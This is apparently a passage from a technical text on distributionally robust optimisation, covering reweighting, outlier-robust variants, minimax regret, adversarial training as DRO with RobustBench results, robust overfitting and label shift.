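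Covariate shift constrains only how identical inputs are labelled, so it allows labels to alternate between neighbouring points, which real labels seldom do. Ben-David and colleagues point out that in a large domain the same input is unlikely to turn up in both samples, so almost any pair of samples is consistent with covariate shift. Methods that succeed under covariate shift therefore also depend on an assumption about how labels vary between similar inputs. The problem can remain hard even under stronger assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found settings where a small model class contains a perfect classifier for the test distribution, but the number of examples needed, most of which can be unlabelled, grows without limit as the domain gets larger.

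Knowing the new inputs is not enough to decide what to do with them either. In another example by Ben-David and colleagues, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For one choice of their parameter, the label is 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. The model has a single threshold and predicts 1 below it and 0 above it. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) puts the threshold at 0.7, with a training error of 10%. All the test inputs lie above 0.9. If their labels are 1, as in training, ERM gets every one wrong, while a model trained on data reweighted to match the new inputs gets almost every one right. If the labels there have changed to 0, the reweighted model fails and ERM succeeds, but the unlabelled test inputs look the same in both cases.

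Many neural-network methods instead learn features whose distribution is the same in both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample showing that such features and a low training error do not guarantee success.

### Why reweighting can leave the ranking unchanged

A good worst-case classifier may well exist for an f-divergence ball that contains only reweightings of the training data, because reweighting cannot reverse a label shared by every training example with a given input. But Hu and colleagues found that if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the classifier with the lowest training error also has the lowest worst-case error over the ball, so optimising for the worst case has no advantage over minimising training error.

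The reason is that the adversary has only two kinds of points to work with. Giving different weights to two misclassified points gains it nothing, because both have a loss of 1. It can replace the weights of all misclassified points with their average, and do the same for the correctly classified points. The expected loss stays the same, and the divergence does not increase because f is convex. The adversary then only has to choose one weight for the correct points, w₀, and one for the errors, w₁:

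> maximise over w₀, w₁ ≥ 0: e·w₁, subject to (1 − e)·w₀ + e·w₁ = 1 and (1 − e)·f(w₀) + e·f(w₁) ≤ ρ

The classifier affects this problem only through its training error e. Hu and colleagues prove that the maximum rises with e up to a value of 1 and then stays there.

The simplest case is a cap on the weights. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that if no weight may exceed 1/α, the worst-case error is e/α or 1, whichever is smaller. The table applies this to two classifiers and adds a KL ball for comparison:

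| Training error | Weights capped at 2 | KL ball of radius 0.5 | Weights capped at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 38% | 100% |
| 6% | 12% | 40% | 100% |

Widening the set makes the worst case more severe but never ranks the second classifier above the first. At a cap of 20, the worst case no longer distinguishes the two.

This seems to contradict the two-type example at the start, where DRO and ERM chose different models. If we read the losses there as error rates, model 1 has an overall error of 14% and model 2 has 15.5%. When each example's weight is capped at 2 separately, the worst cases are 28% and 31%, so model 1 still wins. If all examples of the same type must also have the same weight, the adversary can at most double the share of type B from 10% to 20%, and the worst cases are 18% for model 1 and 16% for model 2. The ranking changes because the adversary can no longer raise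 the weight of model 2's errors on type B without also raising the weight of its many correct answers on that type.

### Training with a smooth loss

The 0–1 loss is hard to minimise directly, so classifiers are usually trained with a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues have two results for this case, with quite different assumptions.

Their first result assumes unlimited data, a model class that contains every measurable function, and a differentiable f. It covers the standard classification losses, including the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. Under these conditions, DRO has a solution that predicts the most probable label under the training distribution for each input, as ERM would. Suppose instead that the model favoured the less probable label for some input. This could be the best response only if the adversary had given that label a larger weight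 factor than the more probable one. But the loss on the favoured label is lower, so the adversary could raise the expected loss by moving some weight to the other label. This would also bring the two weight factors closer together and reduce the divergence, so the original weights weren't the worst case.

The second result applies to finite data and any differentiable model with a single real-valued output, including neural networks. At a stationary point, no small change to the parameters improves the objective to first order. Every stationary point of the DRO problem is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which multiplies each example's influence on the parameters by a factor that grows with the example's original loss.

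The KL divergence gives a neat example. Let m be the model's margin, which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). If the adversary's price on divergence, λ, is 1, the objective from the KL dual becomes

> log E_P[exp(log(1 + exp(−m)))] = log(1 + E_P[exp(−m)])

Minimising this is the same as ordinary training with the exponential loss, exp(−m). The exponential and logistic losses lead to the same decision boundary when data are plentiful and the model is flexible, but the exponential loss gives much more weight to large errors. Under the logistic loss, a confidently misclassified point with m = −5 has about twice the influence of a point on the boundary, compared with about 148 times under the exponential loss. Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification the harm from outliers under the steeper loss outweighs the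 gain in robustness.

### Tying the weights together

Their remedy is to have the user divide the training data into latent categories and to let the adversary change only the shares of the categories. The categories could be the classes, subtypes of a disease, or the places and times at which the data were collected. For the Pearson chi-squared divergence and a small enough radius ρ, the worst-case error is then

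> average error + √ρ · (standard deviation of the error across categories)

In the two-type example, the standard deviation is 0.12 for model 1 and 0.015 for model 2. A radius of 0.25 gives worst cases of 0.20 and 0.1625 respectively, so the objective now favours models that perform more evenly.

Hu and colleagues tested the three methods on eight data sets with the classes as categories, and on four with finer subcategories that they made by merging classes. They used linear models, a KL radius of 0.5 and 50 random splits of the data. The table gives some of the results for classes. In each cell, the first figure is the ordinary test error and the second is the error under the worst change in class shares, both in per cent:

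| Data set | ERM | DRO, each example weighted separately | DRO, each class weighted as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
| Letter (printed letters) | 14.3 / 36.6 | 15.2 / 34.7 | 19.3 / 22.5 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10.0 / 14.4 | 11.5 / 15.9 | 12.7 / 13.8 |
| Satimage (satellite images) | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |

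The structured version had a lower worst-case error than ERM in eleven of the twelve comparisons, all except Satimage with classes, but its ordinary error was usually higher. The worst case in the test used the same categories and radius as training, so these results show that the method protects against a shift the user has named correctly, but not whether it protects against other shifts.

### Where the ranking result does not apply

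Regression is the main exception. The training loss, such as squared error, is often also the loss users care about in deployment, and it takes many values instead of two. A steeper loss can therefore protect against shift, although it also makes the model more sensitive to outliers. The theorem about 0–1 loss also does not cover Wasserstein balls, where the distance from an input to the decision boundary matters.

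Randomised classifiers are another way to avoid the problem. Zhai and colleagues give an example with five classifiers, each 90% accurate, whose errors never overlap, so at least four are right on every example. Used alone, each classifier is wrong on all of its worst 10% of examples. If the system picks one of the five at random for each prediction, the expected error on any example is at most 20%, and the average accuracy is still 90%. Zhai and colleagues built such ensembles with a boosting method and obtained lower worst-case errors than ERM on four data sets. They warn that people could exploit the randomness, for instance by resubmitting a credit card application until the system approves it.

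Finally, the theorem ranks classifiers by their worst case over the ball. It doesn't imply that ERM's classifier is best under the particular shift that occurs, or for a particular group of people.

### Mislabelled points and other outliers

An adversary that raises the weight of high-loss points also raises the weight of mistakes in the data. Suppose 1% of the training labels are wrong and a good model misclassifies 5% of the examples, including all the mislabelled ones. If the adversary can put all the weight on the worst 5%, a fifth of the training signal comes from wrong labels. This share grows as the model makes fewer mistakes on the correctly labelled examples.

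Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, investigated how much of DRO's poor performance this explains. They trained small neural networks on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Two DRO methods, one with capped weights and one with a chi-squared ball, were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated widely during training. The losses fell steadily, so the optimiser was working. The researchers then trained a model with ERM and deleted the 200 examples with the highest loss, repeating this until they had done it five times. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both DRO methods were accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the labels in this cleaned set badly hurt both DRO methods again but only slightly affected ERM.

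The flipping test is the stronger evidence because the researchers knew which labels were wrong. The deletion test removed a fifth of the data, probably including some correctly labelled people whose behaviour was hard to predict. Deleting such cases makes the task easier for any method that concentrates on them.

Their method, called DORO, assumes that the training distribution is a mixture:

> P_train = (1 − ε)·P + ε·(an arbitrary distribution of outliers)

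It minimises the DRO loss for the most favourable P that fits this equation. In practice, it sorts each batch of examples by loss, drops the fraction ε with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. The table shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in per cent, for capped weights. In CelebA, the model has to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. CivilComments consists of online comments, some of them toxic.

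| Data set | ERM | DRO | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 / 69.3 | 68.2 / 68.5 | 69.1 / 69.4 |
| CelebA | 53.9 / 95.0 | 66.4 / 82.8 | 72.2 / 92.9 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 / 92.0 | 63.9 / 89.1 | 68.0 / 90.5 |

The gains are less uniform for the chi-squared ball. With that ball, DORO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA only from 67.8% to 68.3%, well within the margin of error, and average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%. For every method, Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings and the stopping point. They tried selection rules that didn't need those labels, but found none satisfactory.

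CelebA also illustrates the limits of the ranking result. Ordinary DRO with weights capped at 10 improved worst-group accuracy by more than 12 percentage points. But its worst-case error under that cap was higher than ERM's, because its average error of 17% becomes 100%, while ERM's 5% becomes 50%. Training with a smooth loss produced a different classifier from ERM's, and that classifier happened to be better for the groups the researchers examined.

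The settings that worked best lacked the guarantee that motivates the method. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, so an ambiguity set has to allow weights of about 125 to contain a population made up entirely of that group. DORO's worst-group accuracy was highest with weights capped at 4. Loss alone also does not distinguish a rare group from a set of mistakes, so if DORO drops the 1% of examples with the highest loss, it could in principle drop every member of a group that makes up 0.8%.

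### Robust statistics discounts what DRO emphasises

Robust statistics, which tries to undo damage already in the data, treats extreme points in the opposite way from DRO. In the example with costs of 0, 1, 2 and 5, whose mean is 2, DRO with a cap of 2 on the weights emphasised the 5 and gave a mean of 3.5. A robust statistician who suspects that a quarter of the data are bad, and looks for the most favourable explanation, gives the 5 no weight and gets a mean of 1. DORO combines the two approaches by dropping the 5 and then emphasising the higher costs among the other three, which gives a mean of 1.67, less than the ordinary mean.

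The classical tools of robust statistics limit the influence of extreme points. Blanchet and colleagues note that a single bad value can move a sample mean arbitrarily far. Peter Huber addressed this in 1964 with a loss that grows quadratically for small errors but only linearly for large ones, so a point's influence stops growing beyond a certain distance. The steeper losses in the theorem by Hu and colleagues instead give extreme points more influence.

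Huber also introduced the mixture model that DORO uses, known as ε-contamination. DRO can use it in the other direction, as a model of the future: a share 1 − ε of the new data comes from the old distribution, and the rest can be anything. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, compare three sets based on this idea. The formulas give the worst-case loss, and the last column applies them to the four costs with ε = 0.25 and a highest possible cost of 10:

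| What the adversary can do | Worst-case loss | Worst mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add a share ε of arbitrary data | (1 − ε)·mean + ε·highest possible loss | 4 |
| Delete a share ε of the old data | mean of the remaining, higher losses | 2.67 |
| Replace a share ε (a total variation ball) | (1 − ε)·(mean after deletion) + ε·highest possible loss | 4.5 |

If the loss has no upper limit, the worst case over the first set is infinite for every model, as it is for the total variation ball, so DRO cannot choose between models. Classification error cannot exceed 100%, but DRO again ranks models in the same order as their training error. If 10% of the data can be arbitrary, training errors of 5% and 6% become worst-case errors of 14.5% and 15.4%.

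Chen and colleagues make the worst case finite by learning a region that contains most of the data with high confidence. The adversary can add arbitrary data only inside this region, and a separate bound covers data outside it. They report better performance on new data and shorter solution times than standard DRO methods on an inventory problem, California house prices and the classification of online comments. The method assumes that most unexpected data will resemble data already seen, which excludes some of the shifts that a wide set was supposed to cover.

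Outliers cause a different difficulty for Wasserstein balls. Suppose someone typed 105 instead of 5, so the recorded costs are 0, 1, 2 and 105. The true costs are then at a distance of 25 from the recorded ones, and a ball large enough to contain them also contains a distribution in which every recorded cost is 25 higher. In *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, Wang, Shen and colleagues replace the Wasserstein distance with one that first reweights the sample, with a penalty based on the KL divergence, and then moves the points. Reweighting can remove the 105 for a small penalty, so if the two steps are weighted equally, the true costs are at a distance of at most 1.3.

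The smaller ball still contains distributions close to the faulty sample. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that is large for suspected outliers, such as one based on distance from a trusted estimate of the mean. In their experiments, leaving out this prior knowledge could make the method perform worse than ordinary DRO.

### When a whole distribution is noisy

Even when every data point is correct, noise can also mislead DRO if some distributions in the set are harder to predict than others. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two distributions. The outcome is always 0.1 under the first, and either 0 or 1 with equal probability under the second. The learner must predict either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

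| Prediction | Loss, constant outcome | Loss, random outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6 because its worst loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. But no constant prediction can have a loss below 0.25 under the random outcome. Choosing 0.6 over 0.3 raises the loss by 0.21 under the first distribution and lowers it by 0.03 under the second. Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the largest regret, which is the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of the best available model for the same distribution. Minimising regret selects 0.3. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) makes the same criticism of DRO and adds that the problem is especially likely when the candidate distributions differ a lot, because one very noisy distribution can then determine the result.

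Regret also has weaknesses. In another example by Agarwal and Zhang, the first model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 under two distributions, the second has losses of slightly over 0.5 and 0.4, and the third has losses of 0 and 1. Regret compares each model with the best one under each distribution. Because the third model has no loss under the first distribution, the first model has a slightly smaller worst-case regret than the second, so minimising worst-case regret selects the first. DRO selects the second, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice.

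### Three different failures

Critics often say that DRO with a wide ambiguity set is too pessimistic, but this can refer to three separate problems with different remedies.

If the set contains both a distribution and its label-reversed copy, no model does well on both, even with perfect data and exact optimisation. Dropping outliers doesn't help, and neither does minimising regret instead of error, because the two are equal when each distribution has a perfect classifier of its own. The user has to exclude some distributions or obtain labels from the new distribution.

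When the weights are capped, a classifier can still do well in the worst case. A worst-case error of 10%, for example, is far better than random guessing. But DRO ranks classifiers in the same order as ERM, so the extra computation doesn't change which one is chosen. Hu and colleagues also call this result too pessimistic, although a model identical to ERM's gives up no accuracy on the training distribution. Tying the weights together or randomising the predictions can change the ranking.

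Fitting noise can make DRO worse than ERM, and this can happen in regression too, where the ranking result doesn't hold. Both noise and the ranking result probably affected the experiments by Hu and colleagues. When DRO weighted each example separately, its ordinary test error was higher than ERM's in all twelve comparisons, by as much as 10.5 percentage points. Identical rankings would explain equal errors but not a gap this large, which Hu and colleagues suspect was caused by outliers. Removing the outliers might close the gap, but the worst case over the ball would still favour the classifier with the lowest training error.

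## Why do adversarial examples suit distributionally robust optimisation?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although the correct label is unchanged. An attacker might change the pixels in a photograph of a horse so slightly that people hardly notice, and a classifier that recognised the horse before might now label it "truck". The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on such inputs. It is a form of DRO, and its ambiguity set avoids several of the problems that a wide set causes.

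### Adversarial training as DRO

Adversarial training looks for the worst input near each training input and trains the model on that one instead:

> minimise over θ: E_P[ the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of ℓ(θ; X + δ, Y) ]

Here δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the largest size allowed. For images, most researchers measure size by the largest change to any single pixel value, called the infinity norm. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and allows each value to change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

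A neural network's loss is too complicated for an exact search, so the usual method increases the loss in small steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the common settings for CIFAR-10. The search starts from a random change of at most 8 to each pixel value. Each of ten steps then moves every value by 2 in the direction that increases the loss, and cuts any total change above 8 back to 8. The network then trains on the altered image. An iteration of this training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

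Adversarial training is DRO with an ambiguity set containing every distribution that can result from moving each input by at most ε and keeping its label. Under any distribution in this set, the loss at each moved point is at most the maximum in the formula for its original point, so the expected loss is at most the adversarial training objective. Moving every point to its own worst position gives a distribution in the set that reaches this value, so the worst-case expected loss over the set equals the adversarial training objective.

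Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, describe this set as a ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the furthest that any point has to move under the best transport plan. An ordinary Wasserstein ball limits only the average movement, so the adversary can move some points less and others further. Suppose four correctly classified inputs lie 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 2 away from the decision boundary. If no input may move further than 0.5, the adversary can push the first two across, and the error is 50%. If only the average movement has to stay within 0.5, the movements can add up to 2. Moving the first three inputs across uses 1.5, and the remaining 0.5 is enough to move a quarter of the probability on the fourth, which brings the error to 81%.

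Bai and colleagues measured this difference on networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarially robust models. They kept the limit at 8 but applied it to the root mean square of the movements over all images instead of to each image. Average accuracy fell from 57.7% to 45.5%, but only with a loss function suited to the larger set. With two common loss functions, accuracy was 61.3% and 79.0%, higher than under the image-by-image attack, even though the adversary had more freedom. The loss function that lowered accuracy leaves misclassified images alone, so the attack doesn't waste movement on them. Bai and colleagues left training against such attacks to later work, and *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) takes it up.

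### A penalty in place of the radius

Gradient search can miss the worst change to an input, and the training objective is then lower than the worst-case loss. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, prove that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, a very common type with a sharp bend. They also found a version of the problem that gradient ascent can solve.

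They start from the dual for Wasserstein balls, which charges the adversary a price λ for movement. Instead of fixing the radius and searching for the matching λ, they fix λ:

> minimise over θ: E_P[ the maximum over x of ℓ(θ; x, Y) − λ·½‖x − X‖² ]

The penalty for moving an input is λ/2 times the squared Euclidean distance, and the penalty for changing a label is infinite. Suppose the loss is smooth, meaning that its slope with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance. Along any straight line, the slope of the loss then rises by at most L per unit, while the slope of the penalty rises by exactly λ. If λ is greater than L, the slope of their difference, loss minus penalty, falls by at least λ − L per unit in every direction. The difference therefore has a single peak, so gradient ascent finds the worst input.

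A classifier with one input shows how this works. Suppose the correct label is positive, the model's margin equals the input x, and the loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−x)). Its slope changes by at most 0.25 per unit, so λ = 1 is large enough. The adversary moves three inputs as follows:

| Input | Loss | Adversary moves it to | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (confidently right) | 0.01 | 4.99 | 0.01 |
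| 1 (narrowly right) | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| −2 (wrong) | 2.13 | −2.95 | 3.00 |

Ordinary adversarial training would move all three by the full ε. Here the adversary moves an input further only if the added loss exceeds the added penalty for moving it.

If λ is 0.1, the argument no longer applies. For an input at 4, the penalised loss has a peak of height 0.02 at 3.78 and another of height 1.00 at −5.97. Gradient ascent from 4 stops at the lower peak, so training never reaches the worst-case input at −5.97.

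After the search finds the worst input, an ordinary training step updates the parameters using that input. Sinha and colleagues report that the whole procedure takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other adversarial training. They also prove that it converges to a stationary point of the penalised objective at the usual rate for smooth problems.

The main theoretical result is a certificate. With high probability, the following bound holds for every model, every radius ρ and every λ at once:

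> worst-case loss within distance ρ of P ≤ λρ + average penalised loss on the sample + a term for sampling error

P is the true training distribution here, so the bound also covers data the model hasn't seen. It is tightest when ρ equals the adversary's average movement cost, which is 0.17 in the three-input example. The average loss there is 0.82 before the moves and 1.14 after them, and 1.14 is exactly the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.17 around the three inputs. For a radius of 0.5, the same λ gives a bound of 1.47, which is valid but may be higher than necessary.

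### What the experiments found, and what the method gave up

Sinha and colleagues first compared methods on points in a plane, with one class inside a circle and the other outside. ERM and a one-step form of adversarial training both produced lopsided boundaries. The penalty method with smooth activations produced a symmetric boundary that lay further out, away from the larger inner class. On MNIST, all methods were at least 99% accurate on unaltered digits, and the penalty method made the fewest errors under small attacks.

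They also trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, with an adversary that perturbed the next position of the pole during training. They then changed the physics. An episode ends when the pole falls or after 400 steps, and the table gives the average number of steps:

| Change after training | Ordinary controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
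| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

This result is better than the theory guarantees, because the adversary never changed the mass, the length or gravity. It probably helped that the controller's only inputs are the pole's angle and how fast it is changing. Two states that are close in these numbers are also physically similar, whereas X-rays that are close in pixel distance may not be.

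The guarantee has several limitations. The user chooses λ and only learns afterwards which radius it corresponds to. The loss must be smooth, so the network needs activations without sharp bends. The proof doesn't cover the infinity norm, because subtracting a multiple of it doesn't curve the objective downwards in every direction. The guarantee also applies only to modest levels of robustness. On MNIST, the penalised loss had a single peak for 98% of the training images at the main setting. When Sinha and colleagues halved λ, this was no longer true for more than 10% of the data, and other methods did better against large attacks. They call their method "another heuristic" in that range. The sampling-error term can be very large for deep networks, and they leave it out when they plot the certificate.

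Bai and colleagues' approximations are also good only for small changes. They estimate the worst-case loss from the size of the loss gradient at the unaltered images, which takes about half a second for 100 images on one common network, compared with 401 seconds for a standard set of attacks. But when changes were allowed up to the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8, their estimated lower bound on accuracy was above the measured accuracy for some networks.

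### What makes the set easier to specify

An adversarial benchmark fixes the ambiguity set before anyone trains a model. If no pixel value may change by more than 8, that limit determines which distributions are in the set, and nobody has to estimate the radius from data.

Assuming that labels stay the same excludes the label-reversed copy of the training distribution, which would reduce every classifier to guessing. If inputs with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, an altered input is within ε of only one class. Some classifier then has a worst-case error of zero, although training may not find it. The theorem that DRO ranks classifiers by their training error doesn't apply to this ambiguity set either.

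Anyone can also test a claim of robustness by attacking the model, whereas a hospital has no comparable way to test a model against next year's patients. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and better attacks lower that limit. RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and then records any lower figure that someone obtains by other means. One defence from 2020, *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, has an accuracy of 79.3% on ordinary images, 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% under a stronger attack. For a model from 2021, images designed to fool a related network reduced the AutoAttack figure from 71.3% to 64.2%. Occasionally a proof gives a lower limit close to the upper one. For one small network, researchers proved that 32.2% of test images are safe from any allowed change, and attacks left an accuracy of 32.6%, though its accuracy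 on ordinary images was only 44.7%.

Finally, the worst case is worth preparing for when there is a real attacker. Someone who wants to get a banned image past a filter will look for a change that makes the filter miss it, and will try another if the first fails. A new scanner also changes images, but not in ways designed to exploit a particular model's weaknesses.

### Current results

The problem remains unsolved, even with such a clear target. On RobustBench, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.8% of unaltered images correctly, but 0% under attack. The adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 reaches 44.0% under attack, and the best entry, a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, reaches 73.7%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists that model first, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest model on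 the whole leaderboard is from 2024.

Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones to measure how much accuracy the robust models lose on unaltered images. The table's last column gives the average loss in percentage points relative to an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture, where its accuracy was available. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

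| Data set and limit per pixel value | Best robust model, unaltered images | Same model, under attack | Average cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 |

The figures for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet may be slightly too high. Both come from AutoAttack tests of models that use a method called MeanSparse, and on CIFAR-10 a further attack reduced that method's best accuracy from 75.3% to 73.1%.

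Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images to train their best model. They estimated that with more computing power, the same approach would level off near 90% accuracy under attack. Even matching human performance, they estimated, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors.

A perfect score may not be desirable. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images altered to fool their best model, and they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. For example, people disagreed with the original label "horse" for one image. So the assumption of a fixed label can fail even within the standard limit, and a model that keeps the original label is then marked correct for an answer that people would reject. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the attacks need new rules that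 exclude these images.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks also overfit in an unusual way. Their accuracy on attacked test images rises and then starts to fall, usually soon after the learning rate is first reduced, while their accuracy on attacked training images keeps improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this in 2020 and found that the usual remedies for overfitting worked no better than stopping training early.

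In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that Wasserstein DRO has the same problem, which they attribute to sampling error. A ball with a radius of 8 per pixel value contains altered versions of the training photographs but is much too small to include other photographs of the same objects. It therefore accounts for the attack but not for the difference between the sample and the true distribution.

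Their remedy gives the adversary a second budget. It first moves the images within a Wasserstein ball, and then changes their weights within a KL ball of radius 0.1. They prove that, with enough data, the resulting training loss is very likely to be an upper bound on the loss under attack for new data. The amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the dimension of the inputs, though they argue that natural images vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. The table shows their results for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10:

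| Method | Unaltered images | Attacked, best point in training | Attacked, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| Wasserstein DRO | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% |
| Wasserstein DRO with reweighting | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% |

Reweighting halves the decline, from 6.6 points to 3.4. But Wasserstein DRO has a higher peak without reweighting, so a user who can stop training at the right moment would do better to leave it out. That moment is easy to find here, because anyone can attack a set of validation images. On CIFAR-100 reweighting helps less, reducing the decline from 7.3 points to 5.9. A KL radius of 0.2 reduces overfitting further, but accuracy on unaltered images drops to 80.4%.

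### Adversarial training within a common framework

Liu and colleagues combine two ambiguity sets, and other researchers have tried to fit many robust methods into one formula. Bai and colleagues describe earlier work that did this for several kinds of adversarial training, including TRADES, which Bartoldson and colleagues also use. TRADES trains the model on the original image and adds a penalty if the model's output changes when an attacker alters the image.

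*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea beyond attacks. It describes each method by a reference distribution, an ambiguity set around it, and a rule for choosing the worst or the most favourable case from the set. Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples, changes the reference distribution, but its ambiguity set has a radius of zero, as in ERM.

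Their experiments illustrate how much it helps to know the radius. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. ERM had an error of 25.1%. Wasserstein DRO had an error of 19.5% when they chose its settings on clean images, and 14.2% when they chose them on the same kind of corruption as in the test. On data about which chatbot answers people prefer, adding random noise to the inputs worked slightly better than Wasserstein DRO, with an error of 38.8% compared with 40.1%. The framework makes each method's assumptions easier to compare, but users still need information about the shift to choose a method.

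### The dispute over norm balls

Real attackers don't have to keep the change to each pixel value within 8 levels. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a small part of the image by a large amount. Natural changes can exceed the limit too, and even the new scanner that brightens every pixel by 10 levels produces images outside the ball.

Some researchers who work with norm balls share these doubts. Sinha and colleagues write that defences against infinity-norm attacks "do not offer much comfort" once the changes are large enough to see. With a large limit, such attacks can make the whole image unrecognisable, so they no longer test whether a model classifies it correctly. Other norms allow changes concentrated in an important region. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents an automated testing system, reports that testing with several norms reveals failures that testing with only one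 misses.

One answer is to use a different ambiguity set. Sinha and colleagues point out that their method can represent an attack on a small region by assigning an infinite cost to any change outside it. This works for a sticker of known size and position, but each new type of attack needs its own set.

Norm balls are also useful because they are so simple. If a model fails on a set that everyone agreed on in advance, the cause is probably the training method or a lack of data. Bartoldson and colleagues call CIFAR-10 a "toy" data set and find it concerning that even this data set lacks a strong defence, because that suggests much larger models may be impractical to protect. This simplicity is a good reason to use norm balls to compare training methods, but it gives little reason to expect that a model that does well on the benchmark will withstand stickers or new scanners. The test case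 is also less clean than it seems, because some of the perturbed images no longer fit their labels.

For text, even a simple ambiguity set is hard to find. Deleting "no" from "the scan shows no tumour" reverses its meaning, whereas "there is no sign of cancer in this image" shares almost no words with it and means nearly the same. A limit on the number of altered words would therefore allow the first change, which should alter the model's answer, and exclude the second, which shouldn't. Attacks on language models make this harder, because an attacker can rephrase a forbidden request, translate it or spread it over several messages, and no obvious measure of distance puts these versions close together. Developers can train on known attacks, but that protects only against similar ones.

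## Why does label shift suit distributionally robust optimisation?

Label shift assumes that P(X|Y) stays fixed, so the training data already contain examples of the inputs found under each label. Because the only unknown is the new share of each label, researchers don't have to define how far apart two X-rays or two sentences are.

With L labels there are L − 1 unknowns, because the labels' shares add up to 1. The size of the input makes no difference. For a classifier that sorts 224 × 224-pixel X-rays into "ill" and "healthy", there is one unknown, the share of patients who are ill. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes there are 999.

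The worst case is also simple. Let R_y(θ) be the model's average loss on examples with label y, and q(y) the new share of that label. The expected loss after the shift is

> E_Q[ℓ(θ; X, Y)] = q(1)·R₁(θ) + … + q(L)·R_L(θ)

The adversary can change only the weights in this sum. If it can set them to any proportions, it puts all the weight on the class with the highest loss, so DRO minimises the worst-class loss. This is group DRO with the classes as the groups.

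Even when the ambiguity set allows any label shares, a learner can still find a useful classifier. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients as ill. Its error is 10% on the ill and 20% on the healthy, so its overall error is at most 20%, whatever share of patients is ill. The ranking theorem by Hu and colleagues doesn't apply here, because label shift requires all examples with the same label to have the same weight.

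### Estimating the new shares

Often the user doesn't need to optimise for the worst case, because they can estimate each class's share from new, unlabelled inputs. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) do this with an existing classifier's predictions in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*.

Under label shift, ill patients' X-rays look the same as before, so the classifier still flags 90% of them. It also still flags 20% of healthy patients. If p is the new share of ill patients, then

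> 0.9·p + 0.2·(1 − p) = share of new patients that the classifier flags

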